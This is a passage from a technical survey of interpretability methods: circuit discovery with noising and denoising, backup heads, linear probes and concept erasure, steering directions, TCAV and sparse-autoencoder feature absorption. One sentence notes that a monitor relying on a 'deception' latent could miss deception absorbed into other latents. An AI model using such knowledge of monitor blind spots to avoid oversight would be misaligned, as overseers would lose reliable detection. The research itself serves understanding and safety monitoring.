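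Mueller shows this in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, when it continues a numbered list. An earlier circuit contained an SAE latent for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing feeding into it. Applying the same method to that latent's activation, instead of the model's output, revealed a chain leading to it. Latents for particular numbers feed into latents for lists of numbers, which feed into latents for increasing lists. Including every such local dependency would make the report unreadably long, so the specification has to state whether a component must affect the output to be included, or whether affecting another component in the circuit is enough.

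### Combining the two tests

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalized the OR and AND examples to explain what circuit-discovery methods miss. They describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER sums its inputs. Their first corollary is that noising can recover every connection into AND and ADDER gates but not all those into OR gates, while denoising can recover every connection into OR and ADDER gates but not all those into AND gates.

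How much a method misses depends on how it searches. ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), works backwards from the output and tests one connection at a time. At an OR gate, noising $A_1$ doesn't change the output, so ACDC permanently discards that connection. Noising $A_2$ then makes the output collapse, so ACDC keeps $A_2$. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept $A_1$ instead.

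Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients and finds neither connection. Chen and colleagues build their toy OR gate from the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x = A_1 + A_2$. When both components are active, $x$ is 2. The function is flat there, as it was in the example where plain gradients failed the sensitivity axiom, so the gradient is zero and EAP assigns both components zero effect. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for keeping too many. It keeps only one of the two because the second would add nothing to faithfulness.

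| Method | With noising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (one connection at a time) | All of AND, one connection of OR | All of OR, one connection of AND |
| EAP (gradients) | All of AND, none of OR | All of OR, none of AND |
| Edge Pruning (learned selection) | All of AND, one connection of OR | All of OR, one connection of AND |

Chen and colleagues' second corollary describes the smallest circuit that meets each criterion. For the best possible faithfulness, a circuit needs every connection into AND and ADDER gates but only one into each OR gate. For the best possible completeness, it needs every connection into OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate. One is enough for an AND gate because they test completeness by deleting the circuit from the model and measuring how badly the rest performs, and deleting one input disables the gate. A circuit that includes only one of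 an AND gate's two inputs would fail the Mary-and-John study's definition of completeness, which covers the case where $K$ is empty and so also requires faithfulness. Two tools can therefore report different components and both be described as complete.

The remedy is to run both the noising and denoising tests and add the two effects. Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with all three methods, three language tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Deleting the combined circuits damaged the model noticeably more than deleting circuits of the same size found by noising alone, and the gap was largest for EAP. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the Mary-and-John task with 5,000 connections, the number of connections that differed between seeds fell by 127 for ACDC, about 510 for Edge Pruning and about 15 for EAP. Adding denoising improved faithfulness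 for EAP but made little difference for the other two methods. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are better, but the second corollary predicts similar faithfulness, since one connection per OR gate is already enough for full faithfulness.

We can also label the gates by running both tests. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDERs. On the Mary-and-John task, the OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates joined heads with different functions. This is encouraging, because the labeling didn't use any information about function. But the labels depend on how many connections each test keeps. If the noising circuit is too large, some ADDER connections appear only in that circuit and are mislabeled as AND connections.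 Chen and colleagues give the two circuits equal numbers of connections, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model requires the numbers to be equal.

### How models repair themselves

Self-repair is the general name for compensation after an ablation. The researchers who discovered the backup heads guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues made that explanation less likely by finding that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, compensation in that study restored about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found partial repair for many heads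 in the later layers.

Some of this repair comes from heads that aren't backups. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39% of the repair on the Mary-and-John task to two heads that normally lower the copied name's score. When the name movers stop copying the name, these two heads lower its score less.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, connect such findings to the interaction between a component and the rest of the model. They prove that

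$$\text{noising effect} = \text{denoising effect} + \text{interaction}.$$

For the OR gate this is $0 = 1 - 1$, and for the AND gate it is $1 = 0 + 1$. For the strongest name mover in GPT-2 small it is $0.294 = 2.575 - 2.281$, so noising misses nearly nine tenths of the effect that denoising finds. The two tests rank heads almost identically when the clean and corrupted prompts differ by a single word, as in a test of singular and plural (rank correlation 0.996). On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 medium, where the corrupted prompts used unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15.

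Their results also suggest that the label "backup" doesn't fit every head it is applied to. Of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present, so they look more like ordinary contributors than backups. A different head behaved like a backup, with an effect that grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Another lowered the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raised it by 0.24 after the removal.

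Finding such heads requires a test in two steps. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as an irrelevant head. They therefore measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model, then remove a chosen set of main components and measure each remaining head's effect again. They rank the heads by how much their effects have grown. This growth captures a head's interactions with every subset of the removed components at once, and measuring it takes only two runs per candidate, plus two reference runs shared by all candidates.

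With the three name movers as the main set, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Testing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage didn't reveal the backups. Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. A cruder ranking that used only each head's effect after the removal cut it to 0.18 but was worse at identifying the documented backups. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a tool has found the right components.

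The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a separate measure of repair in twelve further tests. The correlation was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. The method also needs someone to supply the main set.

### Do backups switch on?

A newer account denies that backups switch on at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. Instead of simply deleting that signal, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. A unit that switches on when the signal disappears would give a flat line with a sudden bend. They found roughly straight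 lines instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the units, and negative for 52 of those. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a negative slope counterweights. They think such a unit already opposes the signal in the intact model, and ablating the signal merely removes that opposition. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit.

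This is good evidence that the response is gradual, at least on these two tasks. It doesn't rule out backups, because a negative slope is compatible with two different kinds of unit. Suppose $\gamma_r = -0.7$. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 0$, the unit contributes −0.7 in the normal model and nothing once the signal is removed, so it is purely an opponent. If $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.7$, it contributes nothing in the normal model and 0.7 once the signal is removed, which is what people mean by a backup. Either unit would mask 0.7 of the loss from an ablation, but only the backup supports the answer afterward. A tool that reports compensation should therefore give a unit's contribution before and after the removal, not only the change.

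Compensation also matters in practice. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL and measured a repair of 0.97 logits. A backup response contributed 0.51 logits, and the rest came from the release of suppressing heads and from rescaling before the output. The paper also found compensation in a small Pythia model after rounding the weights of selected heads to four bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run.

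### One path, every contributor or the logical structure

A builder can ask a circuit tool for three kinds of report on redundant components.

| Report | $A_1$ OR $A_2$ | $A_1$ AND $A_2$ | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sufficient path | Either component | Both | Showing one way in which the model can reach its answer |
| Every contributor | Both | Both | Disabling a behaviour |
| Logical structure | "Either is enough" | "Both are needed" | Predicting what happens when parts fail |

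The shortest report lists one sufficient path, which noising with ACDC or Edge Pruning usually finds. That path isn't unique, so two runs of the same tool can report different paths without either being wrong. A single path is also a poor basis for removing a behaviour. A developer who deletes the reported path to stop a model from revealing a memorised address may find that the model still reveals it.

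That developer needs every contributor, including the dormant ones, but a plain list can mislead because a head's contribution depends on which others are present. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed. The requirement has to specify in which of these situations a head counts as a contributor.

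The logical structure answers more questions than either list. An engineer compressing a model can use it to see that deleting one of two interchangeable heads is safe but deleting both is not. AND, OR and ADDER gates don't cover heads that oppose others, though, so the vocabulary has to include opposition too. The number of tests also grows quickly. Testing every pair among 26 heads takes 325 joint ablations and would still miss a group of three interchangeable heads. A realistic requirement might be to report the interactions between all pairs in the circuit, then search once for backups after removing each group of heads with the same function. If that search finds nothing, the tool should list the groups it removed and not call the circuit complete.

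## What a concept probe must show

The circuit tools in the previous section are used to find the parts of a model that produce an answer. A concept probe tests whether the activations of one layer contain a piece of information, such as "this request is harmful". A probe can score highly even if it has memorised its labels, detects a related concept instead, or has found information that the model never uses. Researchers have proposed a separate requirement for each of these problems.

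### Training and scoring a linear probe

Researchers often fit the weights and offset of a linear probe by logistic regression, using activations from the last token of each labelled example. They test the probe on examples kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these examples that the probe classifies correctly. Many papers instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

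A probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT, an early language model, to label the names of people, places and so on. The probe was right on 93.5% of words, but always giving the most common label would have been right on 86.1%.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is itself trained, and a flexible one can learn a task that the activations hardly help with. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined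 selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because the first makes it easier to recognise individual words.

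Random tags are an odd control, though. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single tag, so "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb. The best solution is then pure memorisation, and the task looks nothing like language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective, although the paper's other tests had rated it the most selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which directly penalises memorisation.

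A more useful control tests for the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead it to the right answer when patched into a run without that reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat it, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

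### Two concepts that usually agree

Control tasks don't detect a probe that reads the wrong concept. Suppose half of all requests are harmful and half contain alarming words, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.8. With balanced concepts, the share of agreement is $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$. Out of 100 requests:

| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 5 |
| Harmless | 5 | 45 |

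Suppose the activations encode only the alarming words. A probe trained on the harm labels will learn to detect those words and score 90%. If the researcher shuffles the labels as a control, its accuracy falls to about 50%, which gives the probe a high selectivity of 40 points.

Testing the probe on decorrelated data reveals its failure. With 25 requests in each cell of the table, the probe classifies all the agreeing cases correctly and all the disagreeing cases incorrectly, so it scores 50%.

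Usually the activations encode both concepts to some extent, so the result needs careful interpretation. Suppose each concept is coded as $+1$ or $-1$, one activation equals the harm value plus random noise of variance 1, and another equals the word value plus independent noise of the same variance. A least-squares probe for harm trained on the natural mix gives the first activation a weight of 0.40. It also gives the second a weight of 0.24, because alarming words provide further evidence of harm.

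| What the probe reads | Score on the natural mix | Score on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Activations that encode only the words | 90% | 50% |
| Both concepts with noise, after training on the natural mix | 89% | 78% |
| Both concepts with noise, after training on balanced data | 84% | 84% |

On the natural mix, the probe that uses no information about harm scores best. The 78% in the table describes one probe, while the 84% describes how well a linear probe could do on these activations. The two are easy to confuse, so a requirement should specify which one it is about.

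Balancing removes only the correlations that someone thought to balance, so a third property, such as a rude tone, could still explain the probe's score. If two concepts always occur together, no balanced set exists. Even a perfect score on balanced data doesn't show that the model uses the concept.

### Probes on new data

Probes for current models have similar trouble. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using a set of prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words. On these prompts, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, and they kept working when Tsatsos applied them unchanged to successors of each model. On a second set of prompts, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless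 prompts that sounded harmful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier truth probes that failed even on negated sentences, which suggests that they had learned a correlate of truth.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. These probes did much worse on tasks outside their training, especially tasks with long answers, but new probes trained on those tasks still did well. The activations still carried the information, in a form that the old probes' weights no longer matched. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also found that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

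Probes have done better on narrower tasks. In *Legible Failures* (2026), a probe trained once to detect a model's errors did so better than the model's own confidence in all six models tested, whether the test introduced new vocabulary, new distracting text or more interference. But each test changed only one thing, and in deployment several things usually change at once. A specification for a harm probe should therefore list the kinds of text the probe has to handle, including harmless requests that sound harmful, and set a separate error limit for each.

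### Whether the model uses the concept

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a concept by removing it from the model's activations and checking whether the model still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

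Deleting part-of-speech information from BERT cut its word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting random directions cut it only to 89.7%. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, well above the 59.3% baseline, but deleting that information slightly raised word prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy.

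These results need two qualifications. In the phrase-boundary experiment, BERT was given the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a little more than random deletion did. To remove grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions was enough to lower it to 12.3%.

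Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a much smaller edit. They proved that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. If the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average in each class, so weighting the activations can't reduce the loss. For a yes-or-no concept, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The smallest edit that equalises the averages is

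$$r(h) = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

The fraction estimates how much of the concept is present, and the edit subtracts that amount along $\delta$. To erase part-of-speech information from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while the repeated deletion removed 360. Using LEACE also changed which layer showed the largest effect, from layer 6 to layer 11.

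Belrose and colleagues then erased parts of speech at every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older, cruder eraser raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that ignores context. Anyone using only the older eraser would have greatly overstated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

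This kind of erasure removes only information that a linear classifier could use. For example, if a concept is present exactly when two activations have the same sign, the class averages can be equal while a nonlinear classifier still recovers the concept perfectly. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could recover it too.

Correlation can also mislead erasure tests. Suppose the model whose activations encode only alarming words refuses any request that contains them. Harmful requests contain these words more often, so harmful and harmless requests have different average activations. Equalising the averages requires erasing the words. This stops the refusals, while random deletion does not, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the model was using the concept of harm. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this overall erasure from erasure within each class of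 another label, such as whether a request contains alarming words. Harmful and harmless requests already have the same average activation within each of these classes, so erasing harm there changes nothing, which is the correct result for a model that doesn't encode harm.

A significant probe score can't replace a test of whether the model uses the direction the probe found. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the direction scored 0.632, significantly better than with shuffled labels, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour. Removing another direction, which scored 0.710, had no effect, while removing a third, which scored 0.778, reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to establish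 a score above which a direction affects behaviour. Even when removing a direction has no effect, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as with backup heads.

### Changing one concept and leaving the others alone

A probe may find a direction that the model uses for several concepts at once. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the RAVEL benchmark to test for isolation, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. To test a feature for "continent", they run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and overwrite the feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The Cause score is the share of these swaps that change the answer to the new city's continent, here "Asia". They make the same swap in prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak", where the answer should stay "French". The Iso score is the share of those answers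 that stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

On Llama2-7B, with entities not seen in training, features from a linear probe averaged 48.8% across the Cause and Iso scores, and those from an SAE averaged 48.6%. The best method, which trained directly on both goals, averaged 60.1%. A swap that changed nothing would score 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, so its average would be 50%, higher than the probe's or the SAE's. A requirement should therefore set a separate minimum for each score.

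None of the five supervised methods could change a city's country without also changing its language, or separate latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. This may reflect how the model stores cities, in which case a tool that reported two separate features for either pair would be wrong. But the methods edited only one token's activations at one layer, so a wider search might still separate these attributes. The specification should let the tool report "not separable here" and require it to report which tokens and layers it tested.

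### Reading a concept and changing it

Even when a probe reads the right concept, its weights may be a poor direction in which to push the model. Suppose a layer has two activations, and a concept $y$ and an unrelated concept $n$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model writes $y$ along $(1,0)$ and $n$ along $(1,1)$, two directions at 45 degrees to each other:

$$h = y\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1) = (y + n,\; n).$$

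The best probe for $y$ is $(1,-1)$, because $h_1 - h_2 = y$ on every input. It uses the second activation only to cancel the interference in the first, as in the earlier example of age and blood pressure. A probe along $(1,0)$ gives $y + n$, which is zero half the time, so it would be right on 75% of inputs.

For changing $y$, the direction $(1,0)$ is better than the probe direction $(1,-1)$. Adding $(2,0)$ turns $y = -1$ into $y = 1$ and leaves $n$ alone. Adding $(1,-1)$ also raises $y$ by 2, but it lowers $n$ by 1. Because $(1,-1)$ is the shorter vector, it looks better until someone measures the change in $n$. The erasure formula above computes $y$ with $(1,-1)$ and subtracts it along $(1,0)$, which leaves exactly $n\,(1,1)$.

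Some researchers use a "causal inner product", under which measuring a concept and intervening on it involve the same direction (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), this product adjusts for covariance so that concepts that can vary independently become perpendicular. In the example, it would make $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ perpendicular. But a developer who adds a vector to the activations works in the ordinary coordinates, where the two directions still differ.

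Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three recent models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance within the classes. A small $\lambda$ gives something close to the best probe, and a very large one gives the plain difference between class averages. They adjusted every push so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. Steering worked best nearer the difference of averages in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of that vector's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the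 difference of averages, and a direction in between did 27% to 56% better, though this gain shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, add that the effect of a direction depends on the text. Across four models and 50 concepts, steering along the same direction could promote a concept in one context and suppress it in another. They also found that a model's output responds to only a few dozen directions at a time, about 1% of the available dimensions. Restricting probes to those directions improved steering by 17% to 118% and reduced detection performance by about 3%. A builder who wants one direction for both detection and steering can therefore get a decent compromise, but the specification has to require a separate test for each.

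### From concepts to predictions

The methods so far ask what a layer encodes. Users often want to know how much a concept matters to a particular decision, such as how much stripes matter when an image classifier recognises a zebra. TCAV, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, starts with a linear probe that separates pictures of striped things from random pictures. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, are the concept activation vector $v$. For each zebra picture, TCAV computes how fast the zebra logit $g$ rises as the activations move along $v$:

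$$S(x) = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v.$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Any set of pictures gives a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the probe about 500 times with different random pictures and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. For related concepts, such as stripes and dots, they train the probe to distinguish one from the other.

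TCAV uses a reading direction to predict the effect of a change, and the prediction can be wrong. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the logit equals $h_2$, so that it depends on $n$ and not on $y$. The vector for $y$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and $S$ is $-0.71$ on every input. The TCAV score is 0 and passes the significance test, which would mean that $y$ counts against the class on every picture. Using $(1,0)$, the direction in which the model writes $y$, would have given the correct value, $S = 0$.

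Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, raised a different objection, that several concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still explain little of what the model does. Their concept completeness score asks how much of the model's accuracy survives if the later layers receive only the concept scores. A small trained network converts these scores back into activations. If the best such network gives accuracy $A$, the full model's accuracy is $A_f$ and random guessing gives $A_0$, then

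$$\eta = \frac{A - A_0}{A_f - A_0}.$$

The paper's example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent concepts is present. Either concept alone gives $\eta = 0$, and the pair gives $\eta = 1$. TCAV can miss both concepts because each raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the rest.

Yeh and colleagues divide $\eta$ among the concepts using the Shapley value, with $\eta$ as the value function, so each of those two concepts gets 1/2. On a film-review classifier, they found four concepts with a joint score of 0.97. The published shares are 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These add up to 0.90, although Shapley shares should add up to the joint score (the efficiency property). The shares probably fall short because they are estimates, since every subset of concepts needs its own trained network.

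*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) argues that TCAV measures whether a concept is necessary for a prediction and the completeness score measures whether it is sufficient. For example, being a cat is necessary but not sufficient for being a Persian cat. The distinction is useful when writing a requirement, but the proof for TCAV covers only a model's last layer and assumes that the model recognises a class only when the activations point almost exactly along that class's weights.

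Necessity and sufficiency in this sense also measure association, so correlated concepts share the credit. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on harm, and alarming words agree with harm 90% of the time. Harm alone gives $\eta = 1$, the words alone give $(0.9 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.8$, and both together give 1. The Shapley shares are 0.6 for harm and 0.4 for the words, the same split that the conditional value function gave when the model never read one of the inputs. These shares suit someone who wants to know which concepts predict the classifier's decisions. A developer who wants to know whether rewording a request would change the decision should require a swap test on requests where harm and alarming words disagree.

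## Representing general and specific concepts in a learned dictionary

Unlike a concept probe, an SAE is trained without named concepts, so nobody decides beforehand whether a dictionary entry will be as broad as "animal" or as narrow as "corgi". For a text about a dog, a builder can ask for at least four different reports.

| Active on a text about a dog | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | Short reports | A search for "animal" misses the dogs |
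| "Animal" only | Sorting texts by broad topic | Dogs and cats look the same |
| Both, listed separately | Detecting either concept | Longer reports, with no sign that one concept implies the other |
| A path from "animal" to "dog" | Browsing from general to specific | Each concept gets one parent, but a dog is also a pet |

An SAE trained only for reconstruction and sparsity tends towards the first row, and a small calculation shows why.

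### Why sparsity favours absorption

Suppose a model represents "animal" along a direction $a$ and "dog" along a direction $d$, where $a$ and $d$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Its activations are $h = a + d$ on texts about dogs, $h = a$ on texts about other animals, and $h = 0$ on all other texts. Suppose also that 10% of texts are about dogs and 20% are about other animals.

One possible dictionary has a latent for $a$ and another for $d$. On a dog text both have an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations, counts 2. Another dictionary keeps the latent for $a$ but replaces $d$ with the joint direction $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$. A single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ along that direction reconstructs the dog text exactly, and the animal latent can stay at zero. The average penalties are

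$$\text{separate: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.40, \qquad \text{joint: } 0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1.41 = 0.34.$$

Both dictionaries have two latents and reconstruct every text perfectly, so the joint one has the lower loss for any positive penalty weight. Many later SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of their total activation. By that measure the gap is wider, 0.40 against 0.30.

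The encoder needs only a small change to do this. If the animal latent's encoder weights are $a - d$, its activation is 1 on other animals and $1 - 1 = 0$ on dogs. Its decoder direction is still $a$, and every text that activates it is about an animal. Anyone who inspects it will see a clean "animal" latent, although it misses a third of the animal texts.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this failure its name and proved that partial absorption helps too. Let the dog latent take over a share $\delta$ of the animal direction. Their proof doesn't keep the dog latent's direction at length one, as the usual SAE does, so it overstates the saving: the penalty on a dog text falls from 2 to 1. With the length fixed, the penalty is

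$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Their conclusion therefore survives the correction.

The argument relies on dogs always being animals. If $d$ sometimes appeared alone, the joint dictionary could not reconstruct it. Chanin and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four perpendicular true features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could appear only alongside another, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. The effect was weaker when the specific feature sometimes appeared without the general one. If this happened 5% of the time, the general feature's latent still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

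### First letters in a language model

To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues chose the first letters of words as their concepts because these have clear right answers. "Starts with S" is a general concept, and the word "short" is a special case of it. They trained a linear probe for each letter on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model.

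In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead. Its direction was about a fifth as well aligned with the probe for S as latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. When the researchers asked the model for the word's first letter, switching off latent 1085 affected the answer far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using the letter information that this latent had absorbed.

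They turned this into an absorption rate, measured as a share of the words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the latents for its first letter are inactive and one other latent, aligned at least slightly with the probe, affects the answer much more than the rest. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly represent the letter. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

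Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. They didn't consider this a problem in itself, since a user can find and combine both latents. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent is still there. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues traced an example through dictionaries for a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent didn't respond to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

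How much absorption matters depends on how the dictionary is used. The reconstruction still contains the animal direction on every dog text, so absorption doesn't affect a developer who only feeds reconstructions back into the model. But a monitor that raises an alarm when a "deception" latent fires could miss the kinds of deception that were common enough to get their own latents.

Allowing more latents to be active reduces absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tracked general and specific latents in SAEs with about 65,000 entries. With 40 latents active per token, the general latent fired 41% of the time when the specific one did. With 160 active, it fired 91% of the time. The paper concludes that absorption and hierarchy are one relation seen at different levels of sparsity. A builder who sets the sparsity to get good reconstruction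 is therefore also choosing whether a dog is represented as "dog" or as "dog, animal", probably without realising it. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, however, first-letter latents in denser dictionaries fired on more wrong words, although they missed fewer correct ones.

### When specific latents collapse into a general one

The opposite can also happen, with the general latent surviving and the specific ones disappearing. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this absorption too, but "collapse" is clearer because it avoids confusing the two cases.

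They model a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, that share a parent direction $v$ for "fruit". Each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are perpendicular to $v$ and to one another, and $\alpha$ sets how distinctive the children are. All the $r_i$ and $v$ have length one. If $k$ children are present, the activations are

$$x = k v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i.$$

The cost is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. A dictionary of children reconstructs $x$ exactly with $k$ latents. A dictionary containing only the parent uses one latent and loses everything specific to the children:

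$$\text{children: } \lambda k, \qquad \text{parent only: } \lambda + \alpha^2 k.$$

The parent alone is therefore at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \ge \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

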